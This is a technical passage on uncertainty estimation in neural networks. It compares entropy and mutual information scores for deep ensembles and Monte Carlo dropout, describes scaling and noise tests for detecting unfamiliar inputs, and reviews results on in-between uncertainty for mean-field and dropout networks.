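Smith and Gal compared predictive entropy with mutual information on MNIST, using Monte Carlo dropout. They made two kinds of image halfway between two digits. For the first, they blended the pixels of the two digits, which superimposed one on the other and looked like nothing in the training set. For the second, they blended the compressed codes that an autoencoder assigns to the two digits and decoded the result, which resembled a real but ambiguous digit. Over 3,000 random pairs, predictive entropy did not distinguish the two kinds of image, while mutual information was higher for the blended pixels.

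They then tried to detect adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make the network choose the wrong class. Their network told cats from dogs and consisted of a large pretrained network with a newly fitted last layer and dropout before that layer. They used 20 passes per image. For three attacks at two strengths each, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.73. Predictive entropy had an AUROC between 0.05 and 0.48, so it was usually lower on altered images than on ordinary ones.

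Attacks of this kind raise the probability of a wrong class and lower the entropy as a side effect. Far along a ray, growing logits also lower every member's entropy, without any attacker. But mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, as Smith and Gal point out, so an input that drives entropy to zero defeats both scores. They found regions of such inputs, where their dropout network classified meaningless images with high confidence. Pooling the masks of several separately trained dropout networks removed some of these regions.

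Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reached a different conclusion in a much larger comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They tested nineteen methods on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and could compute both the average entropy of the members and the mutual information for twelve of them. The two scores ranked images similarly, which suggests that they don't measure separate things. Their rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

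Some correlation is unavoidable, because photographs that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues replaced the average entropy with the disagreement among human labellers. Its correlation with the models' epistemic scores was at most 0.45, so most of the original correlation comes from the scores themselves.

Mucsányi and colleagues also measured how well each score separated clean ImageNet photographs from corrupted ones, using corruptions strong enough to reduce accuracy by 27%. The average entropy of the members' predictions, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, almost always did better than mutual information. With dropout, the two did about equally well on mild corruptions, but mutual information did worse on severe ones. They conclude that engineers should choose a score by testing it, not by what it is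 meant to measure.

These findings are compatible with those of Smith and Gal, because corruption and attacks affect individual members differently. Blur or noise tends to make each member less sure, which raises its entropy, while an attack makes members more sure of a wrong class. Far inputs also make members more sure, so the members' average entropy, the score that worked best on corrupted photographs, is the worst choice for far inputs. It tends to 0 along almost every ray, even if the members' votes split evenly. An engineer who followed the advice to test, but tested only on corrupted photographs, could therefore choose a score that gives the farthest inputs the lowest uncertainty.

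The two components also cannot stay highly correlated far from the data, where one is always near zero and the other varies with the votes. With a single network, the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated in any region. Its mutual information is always zero, and Ulmer and Cinà cite Mukhoti and colleagues for the result that one network's output probabilities are not enough to tell the two kinds apart.

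### Is mutual information a measure of ignorance?

The most detailed criticism of mutual information concerns its meaning. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) represent a learner's belief about a two-class input as a distribution over θ, the probability of the positive class. The members of an ensemble act as samples from this distribution. The paper then lists properties that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should have.

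Wimmer and colleagues require, among other things, that the measure be largest under complete ignorance, which they represent by a uniform distribution of θ between 0 and 1. Mutual information is only 0.19 nats for that distribution, while the average entropy is 0.50. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 when θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. Wimmer and colleagues object that a learner in this state knows a great deal, namely that the input determines the label. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between predictions rather than ignorance.

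An evenly split two-class ensemble produces their extreme case far along a ray. Each member's predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1 there because its logits have grown, and there is no evidence that the labels are free of randomness. If labels in that region were coin flips, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty would still be zero. The objection therefore applies in full to the decomposition of entropy into two parts, which far from the data assigns all uncertainty to the epistemic part whether or not the labels are random.

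Epistemic uncertainty should also stay the same when the distribution of θ shifts without changing its spread. Mutual information fails this requirement because the same spread gives a higher value when θ is near 0 or 1. The effect is smaller than Wimmer and colleagues report for their example. They give 0.04 bits for a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.08 bits for one between 0.45 and 0.85, but the integrals come to 0.039 and 0.043 bits.

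Mutual information meets the requirement that epistemic uncertainty should not fall when the distribution spreads out around the same mean, although Wimmer and colleagues also claim otherwise. Such a spread leaves the entropy of the average prediction unchanged, and it cannot raise the average entropy, because entropy is concave. Mutual information is the first quantity minus the second, so it cannot fall. Their example also changes the mean, from 0.7 to 0.5, so it does not show a violation.

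Experiments by Wimmer and colleagues give further reason to distrust the aleatoric part. The noise in a set of labels does not depend on how many examples a network has seen, but in three of four settings the aleatoric estimate started high and fell as the training set grew. Mucsányi and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where both parts fell for most methods as the share of training data used rose from 10% to 100%. Wimmer and colleagues also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, nearly all the added uncertainty was epistemic, while with a deep ensemble both parts rose.

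Mutual information is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the label from learning which member is right, which equals the expected information about the members from seeing the label. Houlsby and colleagues introduced it in the second sense, to decide which examples are worth labelling. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics and agree that the score behaves as a measure of conflict should. Whatever the score is called, it suits a detector that relies on members disagreeing far from the training data, because such a detector needs to measure conflict.

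In Young's coin example, more of the same data never reduces the mutual information. This conflicts with defining epistemic uncertainty as reducible, but not with using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty.

The choice of score matters when comparing different kinds of model. Suppose every ensemble member were a radial basis function network, whose prediction tends to 1/K for each of the K classes on inputs far from the training data. Predictive entropy would approach its maximum of ln K, and mutual information would approach zero. This ensemble is ideal by the stricter standard, but a detector based on mutual information would never flag these inputs.

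### Scores that keep growing

Converting logits to probabilities removes information about distance, so some alternatives use quantities computed before the softmax. Mucsányi and colleagues include the variance of the logits across members, averaged over classes, which they attribute to Kendall and Gal. Along a ray, this variance grows with α², as the variance of a regression ensemble does. In the three-class example, it is 0.08 at α = 1, 8.1 at α = 10 and 813 at α = 100.

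Logit variance can therefore flag a far input even when all members predict the same class, which no score based on probabilities can do. However, adding the same number to all of one member's logits changes the score but not the prediction, so it is better to subtract each member's mean logit first. The score also depends on the size of the input, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the training data leave the answer uncertain.

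Gillis and Trappenberg compare mutual information with pairwise divergences, which measure how much members differ from each other instead of from their average. One of these is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over pairs. If one member is certain of class 1 and another gives class 1 a probability that shrinks exponentially with α, their divergence grows in proportion to α. In the example, the average over pairs of different members approaches 0.42α, or about 42 nats at α = 100. This score grows without limit if even one member disagrees with the rest, but tends to zero if all members predict the same class. Code should compute it from log-probabilities, because the probabilities soon become too small to store.

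Mukhoti and colleagues use a method that avoids averaging. As Mucsányi and colleagues describe it, the method fits one Gaussian per class to the outputs of a network's last hidden layer and uses the negative log-density of a new input as its epistemic score. It uses the softmax entropy as its aleatoric score. If the hidden outputs grow along a ray, the negative log-density grows with α², so the method should easily detect very distant inputs. This does not guarantee that it will detect inputs closer to the training data. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, it had the lowest AUROC of all the methods, 0.675.

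### Choosing a score and a threshold

The first step is to count how many members predict each class on inputs far from the training data. If the members all agree in most directions, neither entropy nor mutual information will detect those inputs, and the engineer needs logit variance, a density model or a different way of training the members.

If the members' votes do split, the choice depends on how the system should handle ambiguous familiar inputs. A hospital system that sends every doubtful scan to a doctor should send ambiguous scans too, so predictive entropy suits it. A system that looks for inputs outside its training conditions, for example to detect a faulty scanner, should use mutual information. One minus confidence is convenient when the threshold has to correspond to an error rate, but this requires accurate probabilities, which models rarely give for inputs far from their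 training data. Neither system should use the members' average entropy as its only score.

The threshold should be set on held-out familiar data. If it is the 95th percentile of the scores on that data, the system will mistakenly reject about 5% of familiar inputs. The engineer can then use the table of vote splits to find how many members must dissent before the system rejects a far input.

Suppose the thresholds are the 95th percentiles on familiar data, 0.60 for predictive entropy and 0.10 for mutual information. With five members, a four-to-one split scores 0.50 on both, which exceeds only the mutual information threshold. In the earlier case where 10% of seeds dissent, 41% of five-member ensembles contain at least one dissenter, but only 8% contain the two or more needed to exceed the entropy threshold. Using mutual information would therefore flag that input about five times as often,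 because its threshold is lower.

Changing the number of members requires a new threshold. One dissenter out of ten gives a limit of 0.33 nats, but one out of 100 dropout passes gives 0.06, and it would take three to exceed the threshold of 0.10. Temperature scaling also requires a new threshold, because it usually raises the entropy of familiar inputs but does not change the limits on the ray.

Tuning a detector on one kind of unfamiliar input is also risky. In the ImageNet comparison, the Mahalanobis method, which measures distances between hidden outputs, was best at detecting moderately corrupted photographs, but it had been trained on corruptions of exactly that severity. Deep ensembles did better one level higher, and at the two most severe levels the Mahalanobis method did worse than a single ordinary network. Fitting a threshold to familiar data requires no assumption about how unfamiliar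 inputs will look, so it is better to keep unfamiliar examples for checking the detection rate afterwards.

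## Running the scaling and noise tests

Measuring how an ensemble votes far from its data requires no labels and no retraining. The tester only has to feed scaled inputs to the trained members and record the outputs. The same procedure works for deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout:

1. Collect a few hundred starting inputs of each of these kinds: held-out test inputs, uniform noise, and random directions from a Gaussian with mean zero.
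2. Multiply each input by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, using the same members or dropout masks at every scale.
3. Save every member's logits at each scale. Compute each member's winning class and confidence from them, then the confidence, predictive entropy and mutual information of the average.
4. Stop when the winning classes have stayed the same for several doublings and nearly every member's confidence exceeds 0.999.
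5. Report the vote shares across directions, and the MMC and AUROC at each scale. Give the same figures for the individual members and for a method that reliably becomes uncertain far away.

Doubling the scale α at each step makes it easy to check whether a ray has reached its outer linear region, because the change in each logit then doubles at every step too. In the earlier network with two hidden units, the logit gap along the ray was α − 1, so it grows by 4 between α = 4 and α = 8 and by 8 between α = 8 and α = 16. If the changes do not double, either the ray is still crossing regions or part of the software is not piecewise affine.

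The tester also has to decide whether to scale inputs before or after preprocessing. Scaling raw pixel values brightens an image, while scaling after subtracting the average image raises its contrast. These move the input in different directions, so the ensemble members' predictions can differ between the two.

### Directions and seeds

Uniform noise images all point in similar directions. Raw pixel values between 0 and 1 average 0.5, so every noise image is a plain grey image plus random deviations. The cosine of the angle between two such images is about 0.75, compared with about 0 for two Gaussian directions with mean zero. Convolutional networks also average over neighbouring pixels, which shrinks the deviations. Two thousand noise images might therefore produce only a few different sets of votes, so the procedure also includes Gaussian directions.

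An engineer who can train ten networks can evaluate all 252 possible ensembles of five and report how much the result varies, to show how much it depends on the random seeds. The ensembles overlap, so they are not independent, but a wide spread among them is a clear reason not to trust any single one.

### Reference methods

A single network should become nearly certain on almost every ray, by Hein and colleagues' theorem. If it does not, something has probably cancelled the scaling, and the ensemble's result cannot be trusted either. The test also needs a method that should become uncertain, to confirm that the scores can change when uncertainty does.

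Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, built a suitable one. They combine an ordinary ReLU classifier with two density models, one for the training images and one for a large collection of unrelated images. Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. If r is the first density divided by the second, the probability of class k is

(r · pₖ + 1/K) / (r + 1)

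where pₖ is the classifier's own softmax probability. With ten classes and a fully certain classifier, confidence is 0.55 at r = 1 and 0.11 at r = 0.01. Meinke and Hein proved that confidence tends to 1/K far from the training data, provided that every Gaussian for the unrelated images is wider than every Gaussian for the training images. Under that condition r falls to zero with distance. The formula never changes which class has the highest probability, so it does not affect accuracy.

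A single Gaussian fitted to the training inputs is a reference that takes less compute. Its log-density falls with the square of the scale, so it should detect any sufficiently distant input. The Gaussian returns no class probabilities, so the tester can compare only its AUROC.

### Faults that can spoil the test

Many image programs clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. Scaling a uniform noise image by 2,000 leaves only about one value in 2,000 below 1, so clipping turns every such image almost pure white. Scaling further changes nothing, so a flat confidence curve reflects only the clipping.

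Some normalization layers cancel scaling inside the network. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation, separately for each input. Doubling the outputs also doubles their standard deviation, so the result stays the same. A network with such a layer near its input can have almost constant confidence along a ray, and that confidence can be high without any support from the training data. The theorem does not cover layer normalization because layer normalization is not piecewise affine.

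Batch normalization doesn't interfere with the scaling test in evaluation mode, where it uses stored statistics and is an affine map. In training mode it uses the current batch's statistics, which cancels out any scaling of the whole batch. This is an easy mistake to make with Monte Carlo dropout, because a common way to keep dropout on is to put the entire network in training mode, when only the dropout layers should be.

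Too few dropout passes can hide disagreement, as the earlier calculation for a vote share of 0.977 showed. Too few samples can also make a working method look overconfident. In their paper on infinite-feature networks, Kristiadi and colleagues added to the logits a random term whose variance grows with the cube of the scale, which should bring ten-class confidence down to 10%. They tested it on noise scaled by 2,000, using three Bayesian methods and ten samples per prediction. For networks trained on SVHN, two of the three methods ended at 27.5% instead of 10%.

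When ten votes are cast at random among ten classes, the largest share also averages 27.5%. The excess over 10% therefore probably comes from the small number of samples, and a hundred samples would remove most of it. The third method ended at 22.1%, which suggests some of its samples were not yet fully confident.

The single network's curve helps to separate these faults from real results:

| Single network along the ray | Ensemble or dropout average | Likely explanation |
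|---|---|---|
| Confidence stays level from the start | Stays level | Clipping or normalization has cancelled the scaling |
| Tends to 1 | Tends to 1 | The members vote unanimously, or there are too few passes |
| Tends to 1 | Settles below 1 | The votes are split |
| Tends to 1 | Jumps up and down between scales | The software draws new masks at each scale |

A correctly run test can still mislead if the scaled input belongs to its original class. A handwritten 7 at twice its original brightness is still a 7, so high confidence in that label is not an error. Scaled test images are useful for plotting confidence curves, but high confidence on them is weaker evidence of overconfidence than high confidence on scaled noise, which has no correct class.

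### Scaled noise and image classifiers

The most detailed published figures come from Kristiadi and colleagues, who scaled 2,000 uniform noise images by a factor of 2,000. They tested a single network, a Laplace approximation on the last layer, another on all layers, and deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process on top of a network's hidden layers. Each cell below gives the MMC on the noise, followed by the AUROC for separating noise from real test images, both in percent.

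| Training data | Single network | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace | Deep kernel learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 / 0.1 | 99.9 / 9.6 | 55.6 / 97.3 | 58.6 / 99.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7 / 10.9 | 17.4 / 100.0 | 61.8 / 87.6 | 56.5 / 98.5 |
| SVHN | 98.7 / 11.9 | 27.5 / 99.6 | 62.4 / 94.0 | 48.6 / 99.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5 / 2.8 | 5.9 / 99.9 | 37.1 / 84.2 | 43.1 / 90.3 |

The last-layer approximation came close to the ideal on CIFAR-10 but failed almost completely on MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues suggest that the network design and training procedure may have made the Gaussian too narrow there, which would keep the limit close to 1. The all-layer version did much better on MNIST, so uncertainty about the earlier layers evidently mattered.

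They also tested two-class problems, using the pairs of classes that the networks confused most and noise scaled by 100. On the MNIST pair, the last-layer approximation had a mean confidence of 67.5% on the noise and an AUROC of 99.6%, but it also lowered confidence on real digits from the single network's 99.9% to 79.4%. A method that passes with two classes can therefore still fail with ten, even on the same kind of image.

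The comparison favours the Laplace approximations in one respect. Kristiadi and colleagues chose the width of the Gaussian partly by rewarding high entropy on unscaled uniform noise, the same kind of image that the test then scaled. The single network did not have this advantage. A fair test of dropout against a Laplace approximation would tune the drop rate on noise too, or tune neither method on it.

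These experiments and the scaled-noise tests in the infinite-feature paper omit both deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. None of the studies described here reports an MMC or AUROC for either method on images scaled far beyond the pixel range. For image classifiers, the vote-share limit follows from a proof, but how trained members' votes split remains to be measured.

### Ensembles on ordinary noise

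The infinite-feature paper does include a deep ensemble in a separate set of tests near the data, one of which uses uniform noise. Kristiadi and colleagues report these figures, in percent:

| Training data | MMC, single network | MMC, ensemble | AUROC, single network | AUROC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 42.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.7 | 73.9 | 96.7 | 92.8 |
| SVHN | 68.9 | 48.1 | 96.8 | 98.9 |
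| CIFAR-100 | 29.4 | 45.1 | 93.4 | 86.4 |

The ensemble was more confident on noise than the single network in two of the four cases. Averaging cannot have caused this, because the largest entry of an averaged prediction is never greater than the average of the members' largest entries. The CIFAR-10 members must therefore have had a mean confidence of at least 73.9% on noise, compared with 64.7% for the single network, so the comparison mixes the effect of averaging with variation between random seeds. Comparing the ensemble's confidence with its members' mean confidence would isolate the effect of averaging.

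A serious failure on CIFAR-10 is also not visible in the AUROC. With a threshold that accepts 95% of real test photographs, the ensemble accepted 86.0% of the noise images, compared with 26.2% for the single network. A model can have a high AUROC and still accept most noise images if it gives them all nearly the same confidence. For example, if every noise image scored just above the least confident 7% of photographs, the AUROC would be 93%, but the threshold would accept all the noise images. The tester should report both the AUROC and the acceptance rate at the threshold the system will use.

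On MNIST, the ensemble still failed on both AUROC and mean confidence. Averaging raised the AUROC from 0.1% to 42.6% but lowered the mean confidence by only a tenth of a percentage point. Most test digits also had confidence very close to 1, so tiny differences decided the ranking.

### Scaled medical features

In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) ran a more direct scaling test of ensembles and dropout on medical records. They trained models to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using 588 features from their first 48 hours. The two American datasets had 21,139 and 38,072 stays, with death rates of about 13%. They chose one feature at random and multiplied it by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 for every test patient. They repeated this for 100 features at each scale.

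A useful detector should separate the altered patients from the originals more easily as the scale grows. For most models, the AUROC instead fell to well below 50%. This happened with Monte Carlo dropout, ordinary deep ensembles and ensembles whose members trained on different subsets of the data, whichever uncertainty score Ulmer and colleagues used. Training the members on different data evidently did not make them disagree enough to help.

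The vote-split calculation suggests that the ensemble's members usually agreed on the altered patients. A predicted death risk of 12.5%, close to the average, has an entropy of 0.38 nats. One dissenting vote out of five gives 0.50 nats, which would make an altered patient rank as more uncertain than a typical original. An AUROC far below 50% is therefore hard to explain unless the members voted unanimously on most altered patients.

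The two exceptions among the neural methods were an anchored ensemble, the variant that also did best on the half-moons, and Bayes by Backprop, a form of mean-field variational inference. Both predicted deaths less well than the ordinary ensemble. On the larger dataset, the AUROC for predicting death was 0.832 for the anchored ensemble and 0.611 for Bayes by Backprop, against 0.847 for the ordinary ensemble. Some of Bayes by Backprop's uncertainty may therefore reflect a poor fit to the data.

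An autoencoder and a method based on principal components, which both model the inputs themselves, also detected the altered patients. But both struggled with many groups of real patients that Ulmer and colleagues had left out of training, so a method that detects extreme values may still miss milder differences.

Tabular medical records often have missing values, which programs commonly replace with the feature's average. This average is zero after standardization, so multiplying it by 10,000 leaves the patient unchanged. Such patients pull the AUROC towards 50% and should be left out of the test. A very abnormal laboratory value can be a sign that a patient may die, so a confident prediction may be correct at a scale of 2. However, no living patient could have the value at a scale of 10,000.

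### A regression test with a bounded shift

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates*, a more recent comparison, stays much closer to the training data. It tested a five-member ensemble on car body styles absent from training, and dropout on airflow around wings tilted up to about 2.5 degrees beyond the training angles. These networks predict physical quantities, so neither test measures the vote-share limit of a classifier.

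The study does define a growth ratio that would be useful in a scaling test for regression. This is the factor by which predicted uncertainty increases, divided by the factor by which error increases. A value below 1 means that uncertainty has grown by a smaller factor than error. In the earlier example of ReLU networks fitted to x², moving ten times farther from the data multiplies the error by about 100 and the members' spread by about 10, so the growth ratio is about 0.1.

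### Bounded images and optimised noise

Kristiadi and colleagues acknowledge that noise inputs scaled by 2,000 lie outside the space of images, and they present the test as relevant to problems with unbounded inputs. Medical and sensor data can contain values much closer to this extreme. For example, a patient's weight entered in grams instead of kilograms is 1,000 times too large.

For images, the limit describes inputs that the system will never receive. In standardized CIFAR-10 data, black and white each lie about two standard deviations from the average, so no image can be much more than twice as far from the average image as a typical photograph is. The CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues typically reached extreme confidence only at about eight times the original scale. Members may therefore not have settled on their final votes within the pixel range, so a low vote share at a scale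 of 2,000 gives no assurance about real images.

Searching for the worst image within the pixel range is a better test for these systems. Kristiadi and colleagues started from 2,000 uniform noise images and changed each pixel by up to 0.3 to maximize the single network's confidence. On these images, the CIFAR-10 network with a last-layer Laplace approximation had a mean confidence of 99.7% and an AUROC of 9.1%, although the same method had looked almost perfect on noise scaled by 2,000.

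They also applied the search to the scaled noise, where the approximation's confidence stayed at 17.4%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the permitted change of 0.3 is negligible when pixel values average 1,000. An equally hard test of distant inputs would increase this limit with the scale, to 600 here.

Meinke and Hein searched regions where they could prove that their own method would stay uncertain. They drew a ball around each noise image, then divided the highest density their model of the training images could reach in the ball by the lowest density their model of unrelated images could reach there. If this ratio is below about 0.011, their method's confidence on a ten-class problem is at most 11% throughout the ball. They searched each ball for the image on which each rival method was most confident.

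A rival method failed if the search found an image on which it was more confident than on the median familiar image. Every rival, including Monte Carlo dropout, failed on at least one dataset. This shows that tests on random noise images can miss nearby inputs on which dropout is confident. The search covers only bounded inputs close to noise, so it does not show where dropout's confidence would settle along a ray.

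An engineer who runs this search on an ensemble should maximise the confidence of the averaged prediction. An image optimised against one member may get low-confidence predictions from the others, which would make the ensemble seem safer than it is. With dropout, the engineer should keep the masks fixed during the search so that the objective does not change, then test the images with new masks, because their high confidence may depend on the original ones.

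## Testing the gap between clusters of data

Training data can also have gaps within their range. For example, an engineer may have measured a pump only at low and high speeds. A method shows in-between uncertainty if its predictions are less certain in such a gap than at the clusters on either side. A scaling test cannot check this, because a network's behaviour in its outer linear regions barely constrains its behaviour between the clusters.

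A regression network with one input and two hidden units shows how far the two tests can disagree:

h₁ = max(0, x + 1), h₂ = max(0, 1 − x)

f = 0.1h₁ + 0.1h₂

Suppose the training data form two clusters, around x = −2 and x = 2, and Monte Carlo dropout removes each hidden unit with probability 0.5 and doubles the outputs of the units it keeps.

| Input x | Position | Mean prediction | Standard deviation |
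|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | Far outside | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| −2 | Cluster | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0 | Middle of the gap | 0.2 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Cluster | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 20 | Far outside | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Dropout's standard deviation far beyond the clusters is seven times its value at the clusters, so dropout would pass a scaling test for regression. But in the middle of the gap, the standard deviation is less than half its value at the clusters.

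### Why one-layer dropout fails

Other weights would not help, because dropout's variance is convex in any network with one hidden ReLU layer and no dropout on the inputs. Let aᵢ(x) be the value that hidden unit i receives before its ReLU, which is an affine function of x. A mask only decides which units contribute to the output, so the last-layer variance formula holds at every input:

Var f(x) = p/(1 − p) · Σ wᵢ² max(0, aᵢ(x))²

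The function max(0, t)² is flat for negative t and a rising parabola for positive t. Its slope never decreases, so it is convex. Since aᵢ is affine, its value halfway between two inputs x and x′ is halfway between aᵢ(x) and aᵢ(x′). Each squared term at the midpoint is therefore at most the average of its values at the two ends. The coefficients are never negative, so the inequality survives the sum:

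Var f((x + x′)/2) ≤ ½ Var f(x) + ½ Var f(x′)

In the example, the variance is 0.02 at the midpoint and 0.09 at each cluster. The same argument with unequal weights applies to every other point between x and x′, so the variance there never exceeds the larger of the variances at x and x′.

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) proved this as Theorem 2 of *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*. The proof does not depend on how the network is trained, so no better optimiser, regulariser or prior can avoid the result. To confirm this, they trained a network of 50 hidden units to match a target variance curve with a hump in the middle, without fitting any data. Dropout's variance was almost constant. Applying dropout to the inputs as well removes the convexity, but they proved that the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance among any set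 of points that surround it.

For a classifier, the theorem limits the variance of the gap between two logits, but the confidence of the prediction also depends on the mean gap. Suppose the mean gap rises linearly from −6 at x = −2 to 6 at x = 2, with a standard deviation of 1 at both clusters. The standard deviation can then be at most 1 between them. If the gap is roughly Gaussian across masks, at least 5% of masks can predict a different class from the majority only where |x| is below 0.55, a region about a quarter as wide as the distance between the clusters. If both clusters belong to the same class and the mean gap stays near 6, practically every mask predicts that class everywhere between them.

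### What in-between uncertainty requires

To be certain at both clusters and uncertain between them, a distribution over networks needs weights that vary together. Consider three hidden units whose output weights share one random factor A, with mean 0 and variance 1:

f(x) = A · max(0, x + 1) − 2A · max(0, x) + A · max(0, x − 1)

This function is a tent of height A over the interval from −1 to 1, and zero elsewhere. If the three output weights instead vary independently, with the same variances as before (1, 4 and 1), the contributions no longer cancel at the right-hand cluster:

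| Input x | Standard deviation, shared factor | Standard deviation, independent weights |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.1 |

Dropout makes its weights vary independently because it drops each unit independently. Mean-field variational inference, which fits a separate Gaussian to every weight, has the same weakness. In a workshop paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) explained that a ReLU network can bend at many places between two clusters and still fit both, but moving one bend requires other weights to compensate. A mean-field posterior can't represent that compensation, so it has to either fit the data badly or remove the variation in where the network bends.

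They tested the explanation on two clusters of points from a noisy sine wave. With fixed hidden units and independent Gaussians on the output weights, the variance was convex. With the hidden units still fixed, exact Bayesian linear regression allowed the output weights to be correlated, and the variance rose in the gap. Uncertainty also rose there under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which closely approximates exact inference, so the network itself could represent the higher uncertainty.

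The longer paper by Foong and colleagues contains a theorem for the mean-field case, where the first-layer weights are random too. It covers fully connected networks with one hidden ReLU layer. For an input r on the segment between p and q,

Var f(r) ≤ Var f(p) + Var f(q)

if one of these conditions holds:

- The segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q.
- The segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle, where x_d is one input coordinate, and r is closer to that plane than both p and q.

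If the two ends have equal variance, the standard deviation between them is therefore at most √2 times its value at the ends. This bound is weaker than the dropout result, which allows no increase and applies to every segment.

### Tests on real datasets

In the workshop paper, Foong and colleagues also introduced gap splits, a test on public regression datasets. For each input feature, they sorted the examples by that feature, trained on the top and bottom thirds, and tested on the middle third. The table gives average log-likelihoods (higher is better) for networks with one hidden layer, on standard random splits and gap splits. The Laplace version here replaces the network with its linear approximation in the weights before averaging.

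| Method | Energy, standard | Energy, gap | Naval, standard | Naval, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network (ReLU) | −1.02 | −67.8 | 5.75 | −885.5 |
| Mean-field (ReLU) | −0.75 | −42.4 | 6.04 | −1,961.5 |
| Correlated Gaussian (ReLU) | −1.42 | −16.4 | 3.82 | −2.0 |
| Linearised Laplace (tanh) | −0.82 | −6.5 | 6.40 | −15.7 |

On the naval (ship propulsion) data, the mean-field network was one of the better methods on random splits but the worst of these four on gap splits. A Gaussian log-likelihood near −1,960 corresponds to a typical error of roughly 60 predicted standard deviations. The paper recommends the linearised Laplace approximation, but its log-likelihood of −15.7 still means errors of about six standard deviations, so it made the failure much smaller without eliminating it.

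Gap splits lowered scores only slightly on some other datasets. On the "power" dataset, the mean-field network's score fell from −2.82 to −2.88. The missing third there presumably followed the same pattern as the rest, so a method could predict it well without becoming more uncertain.

### Deeper networks

The variance results hold only for networks with one hidden layer. With two hidden layers, Foong and colleagues proved that both methods can match any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired on a bounded set of inputs. In their mean-field construction, one unit in the second hidden layer computes the desired standard deviation as a function of x, and its outgoing weight has mean 0 and variance 1. If that unit computes the tent, this single random weight produces the shared factor A.

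The dropout version uses two units that compute the same value v(x), with outgoing weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions sum to zero when a mask keeps both or drops both. When it keeps only one, the output rises or falls by v(x), which gives a variance of 2p(1 − p)v(x)² before any rescaling. Dropout on the first hidden layer would also disturb v(x), so the construction averages many copies of the earlier units to suppress that noise.

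The theorem is false at any depth if dropout also applies to the inputs. For example, if a network with one input has an input drop rate of 0.5 and its predictions have a standard deviation below 0.1 at two points, its mean predictions there can differ by at most 0.4. Half of the masks remove the input, and under each of those masks the network predicts the same value at both points.

Training doesn't seem to find these constructions. Foong and colleagues fitted networks with 50 units per layer to two clusters of two-dimensional data. At 300 points on a line through both clusters, they compared each method's standard deviation with that of a Gaussian process, the exact answer for an infinitely wide network, which it should ideally match. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which they could run only on networks with one or two hidden layers, stayed close to the Gaussian process. Dropout and mean-field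 inference often gave standard deviations about a tenth of the ideal size between the clusters and somewhat too large at the clusters. Adding layers did not fix this, and networks with three hidden layers behaved similarly between random clusters in five dimensions.

In another experiment, training started from weights that already gave the right uncertainty in the gap, and optimising the usual variational objective removed that uncertainty. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it rules out the possibility that the optimiser failed to reach a good solution that the objective preferred.

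This had consequences when they used uncertainty to choose which naval examples to label. Each method started with five random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, always choosing the one it was most uncertain about. The Gaussian process for one hidden layer reached a test error of 0.04, against 0.12 with random examples. One-layer dropout reached 0.69, far worse than its 0.22 with random examples. With three hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty helped dropout slightly, giving an error of 0.38 against 0.43 with random examples. The gap doesn't account for all of dropout's poor results, because dropout kept choosing examples from clusters it had already sampled heavily. Its uncertainty there did not shrink, which was Osband's objection.

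### Farquhar's reply

In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) defend simple posteriors by arguing that depth supplies the correlations that independent weights lack. If a network multiplies the weights along each path, two paths that share a weight a can have effective weights ab and ac. Even when a, b and c are independent, the covariance of ab and ac is Var(a) · E[b] · E[c], which is usually not zero. For linear networks, they prove that three layers of weights can make every pair of effective weights correlated. They also prove that a wide enough mean-field network with two hidden layers can match almost any continuous predictive distribution.

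They acknowledge that this does not show that training will find such a network. Matching the distribution closely requires very small weight variances, which the variational objective penalises. Their evidence that good solutions occur in practice comes from other kinds of test. In networks of about 1,000 weights, they fitted one Gaussian with correlations and one without to samples from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Leaving out the correlations made the fit worse, but the difference shrank quickly with depth. On ImageNet, one approximation had the same accuracy, 78.6%, with and without correlations. Neither result shows what happens to predictions in a gap.

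Farquhar and colleagues ran one gap experiment, with 750 points on each side. Three hidden layers of 100 units gave more uncertainty in the gap than one layer did, but less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The result comes from a single training run, and they had tried a range of settings for the balance between prior and data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* repeats the result with the same caveat.

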